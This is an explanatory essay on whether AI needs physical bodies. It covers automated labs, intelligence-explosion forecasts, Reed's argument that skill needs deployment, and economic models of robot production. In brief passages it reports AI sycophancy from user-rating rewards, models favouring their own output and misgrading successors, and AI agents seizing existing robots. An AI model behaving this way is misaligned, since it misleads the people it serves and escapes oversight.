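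The laboratory made and tested 352 samples. Only one of the first 75 samples that the agents proposed was both pure enough and conductive enough to count as a success (1.33%), compared with four of the last 75 (5.33%). This is weak evidence that the agents learned, because at least four of the five successes would fall in the last 75 by chance about 18% of the time. The range of samples is better evidence that the agents were useful, since it covered 72% of the possible pairs among 19 metals.

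| Who did the work | Ginkgo's protein laboratory | Berkeley's materials laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Chose the mixtures, analysed results, suggested new ingredients | Looked for anomalies and patterns, chose the next compounds |
| Robots | Dispensed liquids, moved and warmed plates, measured the glow | Weighed, mixed, heated and ground powders |
| People | Prepared extract and DNA, loaded supplies, wrote the robots' programs, fixed faulty solutions | Sealed samples and took them to an X-ray machine, helped with other tests |

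Fei and colleagues write that they could have automated the remaining steps, but cost, reliability and flexibility made it more practical to leave some to people. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) identify wider problems with early automated laboratories, including narrow scope, equipment that doesn't work well together, and dependence on rules of thumb written by people.

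In an automated laboratory at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, one AI program chose optics experiments while another looked for equations to fit the results. They found a way to steer the kind of light an LED produces, on average 2.2 times more effectively than before. The team had never considered the approach, according to Sandia's *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control*.

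### How much of a body can a model rent?

GPT-5 had no body in the Ginkgo project, but it intervened tens of thousands of times. It therefore had the main advantage that a learner gets from being able to act, according to the argument from intervention.

Giving the AI a body would have added little. A humanoid at the bench would also have had to wait 20 hours for each reaction, and it would have handled far fewer at once. Run one after another, the 36,000 mixtures would take 82 years. If all the plates in a round could have been kept warm together, the six rounds would have needed only about five days of waiting. Most of the six months was therefore spent on other things, such as preparing supplies, running plates in batches and improving the process. Better organisation and more equipment could cut much of that time.

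In the Berkeley laboratory, each heating cycle took 21 hours on average, and two furnaces held up to six samples each. At that rate, 352 samples need at least 26 days of heating. Two more furnaces would halve that time, but a model that reasoned twice as fast would barely reduce it.

Renting has disadvantages too. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20, which delayed the experiment and also changed it in an uncontrolled way. GPT-5 also had to choose from the ingredients and procedures the staff had made available. It suggested enzymes, but the staff couldn't buy most of them. It could only detect problems that appeared in the data, so a person had to look at the liquids to find out why the results varied.

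A model in a datacentre with a rented laboratory already has most of the practical advantage claimed for a body when experiments consist mainly of mixing, heating and measuring standard samples. A rented laboratory doesn't let it operate on a mouse, but a robot with today's hands couldn't do that either. A model could ask Chahyadinata to operate, as Amodei suggests, and would get results as fast as a skilled surgeon works. If Medra's arms learn to use a $2,000 centrifuge as well as a research assistant does, rented laboratories will be able to run many more experiments without anyone redesigning the instruments.

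## Can AI research automated inside datacentres produce skill at everything else?

AI research needs no laboratory animals or furnaces, so an AI could in principle do all of it inside a datacentre. Some forecasters therefore expect the shortage of robots and laboratories to matter much less. They think AI systems will take over AI research and each generation will build a better one faster, until the systems are capable enough to master every other field, including robotics.

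This forecast combines two claims. The first is that there will be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly advance AI by improving its software, without needing more hardware. The second is that a system that becomes extremely good at AI research will also be good at everything else, or will quickly become so.

### How AI could speed up AI research

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained the mechanism with a toy example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. One AI worker writes three research papers in three months, and the ideas in them double the number of workers that the same chips can run. Good ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes four papers, but two workers can write those in two months, and progress speeds up. If it took eight papers instead, they would need four months, and progress would slow down. Progress speeds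 up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much effort as the one before.

Davidson cited data on image-recognition software in which the second doubling took slightly less than twice the effort of the first. This narrowly favours acceleration, but he warned that the data were very noisy. He thought the strongest objection was that AI researchers have to wait for large computing experiments, which can take weeks or months. AI workers could shorten the wait by finding bugs before an experiment starts, or by stopping it as soon as the answer is clear. Davidson didn't think anyone could be confident about how much this would help.

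### What the forecasts assume about physical skill

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his influential *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated researchers would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He also argued that making robots work well is mainly a problem of algorithms, not hardware, so the automated researchers would probably solve it.

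*AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its AI can do all of the company's coding by March 2027, outperforms the best human AI researchers by August, and is much better than people at every cognitive task by December. The last system, Agent-5, runs as 400,000 copies that share a memory bank. It has had no explicit training in most fields outside AI research, but it can teach itself to exceed top experts "from easily available materials".

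Physical work takes longer in the scenario. In 2028, Agent-5 instructs people through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year. The scenario describes how the robots get built in much more detail than how they learn to use their hands.

*AI 2027* also includes an exception to easy transfer, since some skills in the scenario depend on practice even within AI research. An earlier system, Agent-3, is superhuman at coding but weaker at research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, because feedback is slow and data are scarce. OpenBrain has to build special training environments to teach it.

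The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

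The current forecast timeline is much shorter. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" would arrive before 2028.

They define this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, but they also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. These differ because some expert tasks, such as implanting lenses in the brains of mice, aren't white-collar work. Under the second description, the forecast could come true while robots still struggled to load a dishwasher.

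### Is AI research speeding up?

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) reports that, by METR's estimate, the scores of Anthropic's models on an internal index had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, about 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

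METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original pace of 1 gives about 1.7, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues use for the acceleration due to AI. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. But METR's public report omits the evidence for an important step in its argument, that changes in the growth of computing power can't explain the acceleration.

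In October, however, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's own work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

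Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November. According to The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because Google had released newer models by the time of the interview, and AI can contribute to progress without making it faster. But a capability index tracked over time is better evidence of a speed-up than an executive's remark, particularly when he also calls leading in AI the company's top priority.

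Anthropic may be further along than Google. In either case, 凤凰网 notes that most of the tests in the Anthropic index have clear goals and checkable answers. A faster rise on such tests is good evidence about AI research and programming, but much weaker evidence about restaurants or robots.

### Reed's argument that skill needs deployment

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that superhuman ability in other fields would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Reed thinks AI systems isolated in a datacentre would keep raising their test scores, but their ability outside it would lag far behind.

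Reed starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Models have uneven abilities. They could outscore law graduates on the bar exam, yet be unable to practise law and still lose at noughts and crosses. Reed infers that models get good at what they practise rather than accumulating a single general ability. He cites Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, where one engineer might spend a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure. If ability carried over easily to new tasks, AI companies would have less reason to pay for skills one at a time.

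The next premise is that AI companies lack the data to practise most tasks. The internet has plenty of advice about raising money for a start-up, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. Programming is an exception because the code online is the work itself. Reed writes that for most other tasks, the current approach is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

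The comparison supports Reed's point about practice but also limits his conclusion. The real AlphaZero needed neither commentary nor human games, because it had the rules and could practise against itself in a datacentre. So a model may be able to practise inside a datacentre if someone can write down what each move does and who has won, but nobody can do that for running a restaurant.

One reply to Reed is that AI researchers could greatly improve sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each example. People learn many skills from far less data than models need, so there seems to be room for improvement. Reed doubts that the industry has a good record of improving sample efficiency, and thinks much of its apparent progress came from better data. His main answer is that even a model that learned a thousand times more from each example would still need examples.

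Reed also rejects simulation as a substitute, for two reasons. First, the automated researchers couldn't tell whether success in the simulation would carry over to the real world. On SWE-bench, a programming test, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Similarly, a model might train its successor in a simulated restaurant where the diners love a dish that real diners would send back. The successor would learn to cook that dish, and more research in the datacentre would only make it better at pleasing simulated diners.

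His second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge scattered among many people. Reed suggests that some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people make choices. The diners themselves may not know whether they would pay $20 for a new dish until they see it on the menu, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy.

This second reason applies much more to markets than to physical skills. How slippery a wet glass is doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so better simulators could in principle let AI systems practise handling one.

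Reed concludes from these premises that AI systems will have to acquire most skills through deployment in real work. The alternative is for AI companies to recreate parts of the economy themselves, for example by building factories and hiring workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. NVIDIA's recordings of people at work are a step in that direction. Reed expects either route to be slow and expensive. He would welcome this, and tells readers to discount his argument for that reason.

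### Transfer or targeted training?

General-purpose models have rapidly overtaken specialised models that practised moving robot arms, which seems to contradict Reed's first premise. If general reasoning explains this rise, practice matters less than Reed thinks, but the rise fits his account quite well if AI companies trained the general-purpose models specifically for robots.

Transfer from coding and targeted training probably both contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at controlling robots. Models that are better at coding tend to be better at controlling robots, which suggests transfer. But Astra did better with robots than its coding ability predicted, which suggests targeted training.

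Even targeted training would support Reed's conclusion only if it used real robots, because training in a simulator would show that a datacentre can provide the practice Reed says it can't.

As another example, Reed says Claude can write compellingly about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because its training rewarded advice that looks good rather than play that wins. Models have since improved at a similar game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a video game about building a deck of cards, to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. This weakens Reed's example, but it isn't clear evidence of transfer, because the game is a program and a company could have let its models practise it in a datacentre.

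Evidence from tasks that can't be scored automatically supports Reed better. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether the models could replace its staff. The verdict was "not yet". Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the two models roughly tie on its index of benchmarks, but that Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65% on Epoch's own tasks, which were graded by hand. So models with similar benchmark scores can differ considerably at real work.

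The models in Epoch's tests also preferred their own output to better human work. Reed worries about this kind of mistake because an automated researcher with this bias could make its successor worse and record the change as an improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that even abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. AI companies have more experience of AI research than of almost anything else they might want to automate.

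A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different objection based on grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts getting new examples right. If broad competence arrived the same way, years of fixing one failure at a time wouldn't be evidence that the next year would be similar. But nobody knows how much training this would take, as the commenter acknowledged, and grokking on a small problem is very different from learning to run a company.

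### Learning on the job

An AI system wouldn't need to master every skill inside the datacentre if it could learn quickly after leaving. Researchers call this continual learning. Today's models mostly keep the same weights between training runs, so when an agent learns something during a task, it usually has to store it as notes.

In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, they go home, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to read before playing for the first time. However good the notes become, no student is likely to play well. Patel thinks models that do well on tests are still hard to use as employees because they similarly can't improve with practice.

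Reed doubts that automated AI researchers in a datacentre could invent a better way to learn, because they would need a diverse set of real problems to tell which method was best. This is probably his weakest reply, because they could collect 1,000 games and pieces of software, develop the method on 900 of them, and measure how quickly an AI using it learned the other 100. Reed points out that the human ability to learn evolved on diverse problems, but people can also learn to drive, which was not one of them.

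Our ancestors did practise with physical objects, though. A method that learns software quickly may depend on undoing mistakes and trying again, and it could do badly in a kitchen, where some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone. The researchers might not discover this until they tried the method on a robot.

In a December 2025 essay, Patel agrees with Aschenbrenner that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms. He argues that people need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so robotics would largely be solved if an AI could learn as well as a person.

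But people learn to steer a robot after decades of using their own hands. They already know roughly how a towel will hang and when a cup is about to tip, so they only have to learn the controls. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of their success comes from a better way of learning and how much from earlier physical experience. An AI might get some of that experience from video and simulation, but a better learning algorithm alone wouldn't supply it.

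Continual learning would still weaken Reed's argument about sample efficiency. A model may have no examples of a job while it is in the datacentre, but it gets some on its first day at work. GR00T 2 learned new tasks from five demonstrations each, after extensive training on other robot data. If a future system needed only a few hours of practice for most jobs, it would still have to be deployed to get that practice, but this might not delay it for long.

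### Sharing what copies learn

Patel expects deployment to make AI improve very quickly once models can learn on the job. AI systems would do different jobs throughout the economy and combine what they learned, so one model would in effect be learning every job at once. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", and thinks it could produce superintelligence without further progress in algorithms. Patel and Reed agree that the skills would come from deployment, but Patel is much less confident that progress would therefore be gradual.

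Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* makes a related argument, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图：1亿人类水平的AI就是ASI* (2026). It describes a scenario in which 1,000 human-level AI systems multiply tenfold each year, reaching 100 million after five years. The report argues that if they shared their knowledge and thought 100 times faster than people, the group would count as a superintelligence even if no single copy became more intelligent. It also discusses several obstacles.

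Sharing experience between copies of a model helps most when learning needs many examples, and least when each result takes a long time. Suppose that 10,000 copies of the cooking model each help to run a kitchen for 40 hours a week. Together they would gain 400,000 hours of experience a week, or about 200 years of full-time work. This would be a huge advantage for learning which instructions confuse new staff, or how to deal with a rare allergy. But finding out whether a new restaurant will still be popular in two years would still take two years, although the copies would then have 10,000 results instead of one.

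What the copies share also matters. If the memory bank in *AI 2027* contained only notes, it would have the same weakness as Patel's saxophone lessons. Retraining the weights on everyone's experience could pass on the skill itself, but the company would need customers' permission to use the data, and retraining takes time. Physical skills can also be shared, as Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding model showed, but a robot has to gain the experience first.

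### Contact with the world without a body

Deployment is not the same as embodiment. An agent that sends an email and gets an angry reply has had contact with the world, and it has no body. Most of Reed's own examples need this kind of contact, or someone else's help:

| Task | What would count as success | How an AI could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money for a start-up | Investors agree to pay | Talk to investors online |
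| Managing a large company | The company does well for years | Use its accounts and talk to its staff |
| Designing a better drone for Ukraine | The drone works at the front | Get reports and recordings from the people who fly it |
| Curing Alzheimer's disease | Patients improve | Have doctors run a clinical trial |
| Winning a knife fight | Fairly obvious | Have a body |

Only the last of these requires the AI to move for itself. Drone design and medicine require physical tests, but people can run them and report the results.

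Millions of people already use software agents, and their use can produce a lot of this feedback. A coding agent's user may accept its work, rewrite it or report the next day that it broke something. These responses are closer to a maintainer's judgement than an automatic grade is, so deployment can correct some of the errors that Reed describes on SWE-bench. AI companies also use their own agents for programming and some marketing and legal work, which Reed acknowledges as an exception to his argument.

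Feedback from users can also train a model towards the wrong goal. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem. The ratings came from real people, but they measured whether someone liked an answer rather than whether it was good for them. Goodhart's law therefore applies outside the datacentre too, and an agent needs to observe what happens after people take its advice.

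AI research automated inside datacentres can often produce skill at physical work by relying on people's senses. For example, someone might point a phone at a leaking pipe and have an agent tell them which nut to tighten. If the leak stops, the agent learns that its diagnosis was right. After a million such calls, it might be better than any plumber at diagnosing faulty pipes from pictures.

An agent that watched a video of a person tightening a nut would still not have learned how to do it. The person felt the resistance, adjusted their grip when the wrench slipped and stopped before the thread broke, and none of this was in the video. The agent could learn some of it if the wrench had a force sensor. But to learn from its own mistakes instead of the person's, it would have to control something that turns the wrench, and sense what happens quickly enough to stop.

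## How do bodies limit what a large population of AI agents can do in the economy?

An AI agent that could diagnose every leaking pipe in a city still couldn't fix more of them than the city's plumbers have time for. How much this limits a large population of agents depends on how much of the economy's work is physical, and on the extent to which better diagnosis can make up for a shortage of manual workers.

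### How much work needs a body?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated the share of US jobs that people could do entirely from home. Dingel and Neiman used surveys from O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. They ruled out an occupation if any of 15 conditions applied, such as most workers being outdoors every day, or handling objects being very important. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and paid 46% of wages. The share of jobs that could be done at home was zero in food preparation and serving. It was 51% in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and less than 25% in Mexico and Turkey.

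Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound because they excluded only the jobs that clearly couldn't be done from home. They counted nearly all of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, since schools were teaching remotely at the time. Without the teachers, the share would fall by about six percentage points. Their method also counted childcare workers as able to work from home, which is questionable.

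Most jobs mix tasks that can be done remotely with tasks that can't. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), Matthew Barnett had GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and found that about 34% were remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. Agents working from a datacentre could therefore take over parts of many jobs but the whole of relatively few.

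Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, measured physical work directly. About 30% of US workers need to use their feet or legs, 34% don't use a keyboard, and 44% are in manual occupations. These figures are lower than the 66% of tasks that need a person on site under Barnett's labels, partly because some work requires a person's presence but little movement. For example, Kording and Marinescu class courtroom advocacy as physical, but a barrister could do most of it without using their legs. Estimates of the physical share therefore range from about 30% to 66%, and this range affects forecasts a great deal, as we will see.

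### When thinking is abundant and hands are scarce

Suppose a restaurant replaces its manager with a hundred agents, which plan menus, order ingredients and draw up rotas. Less food goes to waste and bookings spread more evenly over the evening, but the kitchen still has four cooks and one oven. Extra agents soon have nothing useful to do, unless the restaurant starts selling something that needs less cooking, such as online classes.

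Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from given inputs. If D is cognitive work, P is physical work and Y is output, a simple one is:

Y = [0.5 × D^r + 0.5 × P^r]^(1/r)

Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If physical work becomes 1% more expensive relative to cognitive work, firms raise their ratio of cognitive to physical work by about 2% when the elasticity is 2, and by about 0.5% when it is 0.5.

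Now hold physical work at 1 and add agents:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | With 100 times | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.5/D + 0.5/P), which has the same form as Amdahl's law. Without more physical work, output can't double, however many agents there are. Once cognitive work has risen a hundredfold, doubling it again adds about half a per cent to output, while doubling physical work adds 98%. At an elasticity of 2, output has no ceiling, because firms can keep substituting cognitive work for physical work.

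Barnett gives a historical example of each pattern. Machines made farming vastly more productive, but people wanted only so much more food, and agriculture shrank to 1–2% of US output. Powered looms made British textiles more productive, and the industry grew into a key part of the economy. If cognitive work follows the same pattern as farming, automating it will matter less and less as the work gets cheaper.

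### Two forecasts and their elasticities

Kording and Marinescu expect something like the farming pattern. They argue that intelligence helps people make good use of the hands and machines they have, but nobody can do better than perfect use. They call this effect intelligence saturation. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* illustrates it with a baseball batter, who could have an infinitely clever brain and still miss the balls that are out of reach.

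They use an elasticity of 0.6 between physical and cognitive work. No one has measured this directly, so they borrowed an estimate for capital and labour in US manufacturing, on the grounds that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. This is a loose fit, since a welder's labour is largely physical. They also point out that computers added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, although computing power grew enormously. Early studies also found that chatbots saved users only about 3–5% of their time. But those chatbots helped with parts of a job, so the studies are weak evidence about agents that can do all of it.

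Output can grow a great deal before it saturates. With their baseline values, Kording and Marinescu's equations give a ceiling of roughly 18 times the output of an economy with no automation. The ceiling is so high because, in their model, physical work initially earns only about a quarter of income and everyone who loses a desk job moves into physical work. They chose the weight on physical work for illustration, so the figure of 18 is not a forecast.

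Barnett estimates how much US output would grow if AI multiplied remote work by 100 to 1,000, which might take tens of billions of digital workers, and half of the people it displaced moved to tasks that must be done in person. The result depends on how easily remote work can substitute for in-person work. Output roughly doubles if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, which he considers too pessimistic, and grows more than tenfold if it is 10, which he thinks is more likely.

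Barnett's pessimistic result is easy to check. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 1 divided by the physical share, and 1/0.66 is about 1.5. The displaced workers increase physical work by about a quarter, which raises the ceiling to 1.9. This forecast is far below Kording and Marinescu's ceiling, even though the elasticities are nearly the same, mainly because Barnett counts much more work as physical. When the elasticity is below 1, the physical share can matter just as much as the elasticity, though people who argue about AI and growth tend to concentrate on the elasticity.

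Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity comes from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. When he fitted the production function to US data since 2008, including the pandemic, he got an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns against taking the number seriously. He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones. Most were between 1 and 3, and correcting for researchers' tendency to publish low values suggested about 4.

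*Comment on Barnett 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the tasks that went remote during the pandemic were the ones best suited to it, so we can learn little from them about the tasks that stayed in person. Government spending also supported output at the time. And a shift of that size can't show what would happen if remote work grew a hundredfold, because bottlenecks that hardly mattered before might become severe.

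These objections seem right. Accountants who worked from home during the pandemic still ate food that other people had grown, packed and delivered. The pandemic showed that many office workers don't need an office, but it didn't show that accounting can replace deliveries. Skill is also a poor guide to whether a job requires physical presence, because surgeons are highly skilled and have to be in the room, while many call-centre workers aren't highly skilled and can work remotely.

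The elasticity probably also rises with time. A hospital can't replace nurses with software this month, but over ten years it might redesign its wards around remote monitoring so that each nurse can care for more patients. So an elasticity below 1 is the better guess for the first few years after agents become abundant. Nobody has good evidence about the longer run.

### Ten agents to a robot, or a thousand

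A company with enough chips can start a million copies of a model in the time it takes to load them, but factories have to build any robots those copies use. Even if a model thinks 100 times faster than a person, its robot can only do physical work as fast as its arms can move.

Factories worldwide have about 5 million working industrial robots and installed more than 600,000 in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which is healthy growth for an industry but very slow compared with software.

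Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a tiny base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 in 2025. Estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 worldwide from the market-research firm IDC. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two lower counts, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put the number above 40,000.

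If we take IDC's figure and assume the robots from 2025 still work, there were about 40,000 fairly new humanoids by the middle of 2026. Amodei's country of geniuses has 50 million members in his later essay. If they shared the world's robots equally, each would get this much time:

| Robots | Number | Agents per robot | Each agent's turn per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million | 10 | 2.4 hours |
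| Humanoids made from January 2025 to June 2026 | about 40,000 | 1,250 | 69 seconds |

An agent that thinks ten times faster than a person could do almost ten days' worth of human thinking between its 69-second turns using a humanoid. If there were 20 billion agents, which is in the range Barnett has in mind, half a million would share each humanoid.

Most agents would have no use for a robot, and not all robots are available to those that would. Industrial robots mostly stay in one place and are already in use. Denain and Rivière write that most humanoids go to research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work.

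The price of robots is not the main obstacle. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock.

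This calculation leaves out the cost of running the model. On the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracked, the best language model cost about $11 to $12 per three-minute attempt, or roughly $230 an hour. At that rate, the model would cost more than the robot's body within a week, and it would fail nine times out of ten. The cost of running models is falling quickly, so Binder's calculation may well prove right eventually.

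### Borrowing human hands

People are the largest supply of capable bodies. Billions of people do physical work, and they can already handle wet glasses, laundry and stairs. If 50 million AI agents each directed 40 workers, they would direct 2 billion people in all. If the agents worked at ten times human speed, each worker would get as much attention as they would from a human supervisor with four workers.

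AI guidance could help new employees a lot. An apprentice electrician with an AI expert watching through a phone or glasses could do jobs that would otherwise need years of training, and the expert would never be busy with someone else. An experienced electrician would gain less, perhaps by avoiding a wasted trip for the wrong part. Instruction also has limits. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 language models gave novices no clear advantage in completing laboratory work.

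Human workers need pay, sleep and some reason to cooperate, and they may refuse an instruction that seems pointless or wrong. Their ability to refuse is an important safeguard when the agents' aims are harmful, and it would weaken as robots replaced human workers.

Agents could also operate machines that already exist. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have built structures underwater and performed surgery remotely. Binder takes this as proof that hardware isn't what limits robots, because the machines do skilled work whenever a competent person controls them. Remote control used to be worth paying for only where a person couldn't go. A cheap enough AI operator would change that for cranes, excavators and tractors, though many of them would first need cameras and electronic controls.

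Some kinds of body are already plentiful. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. However, most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, and even a highly capable AI could do little with one besides clean floors.

Amodei suggested that the geniuses could take control of existing robots. Based on these numbers, they would currently gain many vehicles, drones and fixed arms, but few machines that could repair a power line or replace a failed part in a datacentre. They would still depend on people for that kind of work.

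### How fast could factories make bodies?

Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good at most manual work and buyers wanted as many as they could get. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion without help from superhuman AI.

Building humanoid robots in large numbers would first require new factories. A company in China can build one in six to nine months with unlimited money, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting a car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about as much floor space as 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

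The parts most likely to run short are reducers, precision gears that sit between a motor and a joint. A small motor spins fast but weakly, and a reducer trades that speed for enough force to lift a leg. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, so the world's entire annual output of suitable ones would be enough for about 500,000 robots. Better hands would make the shortage worse because they need many actuators. Tesla's latest design has around 50 in each hand. By contrast, the world makes 7 billion cameras a year, far more than robots could use.

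If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and say that more than 15 million would need unusually good luck. A full year at 10 million would produce one new humanoid for every five of Amodei's 50 million geniuses, up from one for every 1,250. But this assumes the number of agents stays the same for three years, which seems unlikely.

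### Robots that build robots

The limit would loosen much faster if robots could build more robots. Tom Davidson, whose toy example of AI research appeared earlier, wrote about this with Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought. *The industrial explosion* (2025) describes three stages:

| Stage | What does the physical work | How fast output could grow |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following AI instructions | About tenfold within a few years |
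| Autonomous robot factories | Robots that build robots and factories | Doubling about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Tiny machines that build things almost atom by atom | Doubling in days or weeks |

The tenfold gain in the first stage would be hard for people to achieve. If 30% of workers now do physical jobs and everyone else joined them, the physical workforce would grow by a factor of 3.3, and each worker would still have to produce three times as much as before. That might be possible in countries where workers have poor tools and little training, but it seems less likely in a German car plant. The new workers would also need equipment, which someone would have to make.

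In the second stage, growth would speed up as factories gained experience and costs fell. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. In the middle of that range, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, the next three nine months, and so on. However many doublings followed, the total time would never exceed six years. Across the whole range, that limit would be between two and ten years. Physical limits would stop the acceleration before doublings became instantaneous, but a slow start would still be weak evidence that growth would stay slow.

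The third stage has a precedent in biology. Many small organisms can double their numbers in days, so such speeds are physically possible, but nobody knows how to make machines that reproduce like this and also build houses.

Binder reaches a similar figure for the second stage using a different method. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore it takes to make aluminium. Binder adds the robots and chips that would replace workers, then finds the mix of industries that would grow fastest if the economy put all its output into making more factories, machines and materials. With American production methods from 2017 and no new technology, output would double about once a year. Allowing for construction time, it would still double in well under two years.

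Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and because many more factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. Binder doesn't expect yearly doubling to begin at once. The world has few automated factories and few tools for making more, so electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods might rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machines and builders.

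#### Energy, materials, permits and dexterity

A reader of *The industrial explosion* on the forum LessWrong objected that a factory powered by solar panels can't copy itself faster than its panels supply the necessary energy. A typical panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy that went into making it. If all of that energy went into making more panels, the number of panels would double in about eight months. Doubling every week would require panels that take about 1/36 as much energy to make. The objection is therefore serious for the third stage, but present-day panels could just about support a yearly doubling. A factory also needs energy for everything else it makes, and Binder estimates that replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would push the doubling time closer to two years.

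Raw materials seem less of a problem. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's model, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth very much. He expects cheap oil, but not the main minerals, to run out after the economy has grown severalfold.

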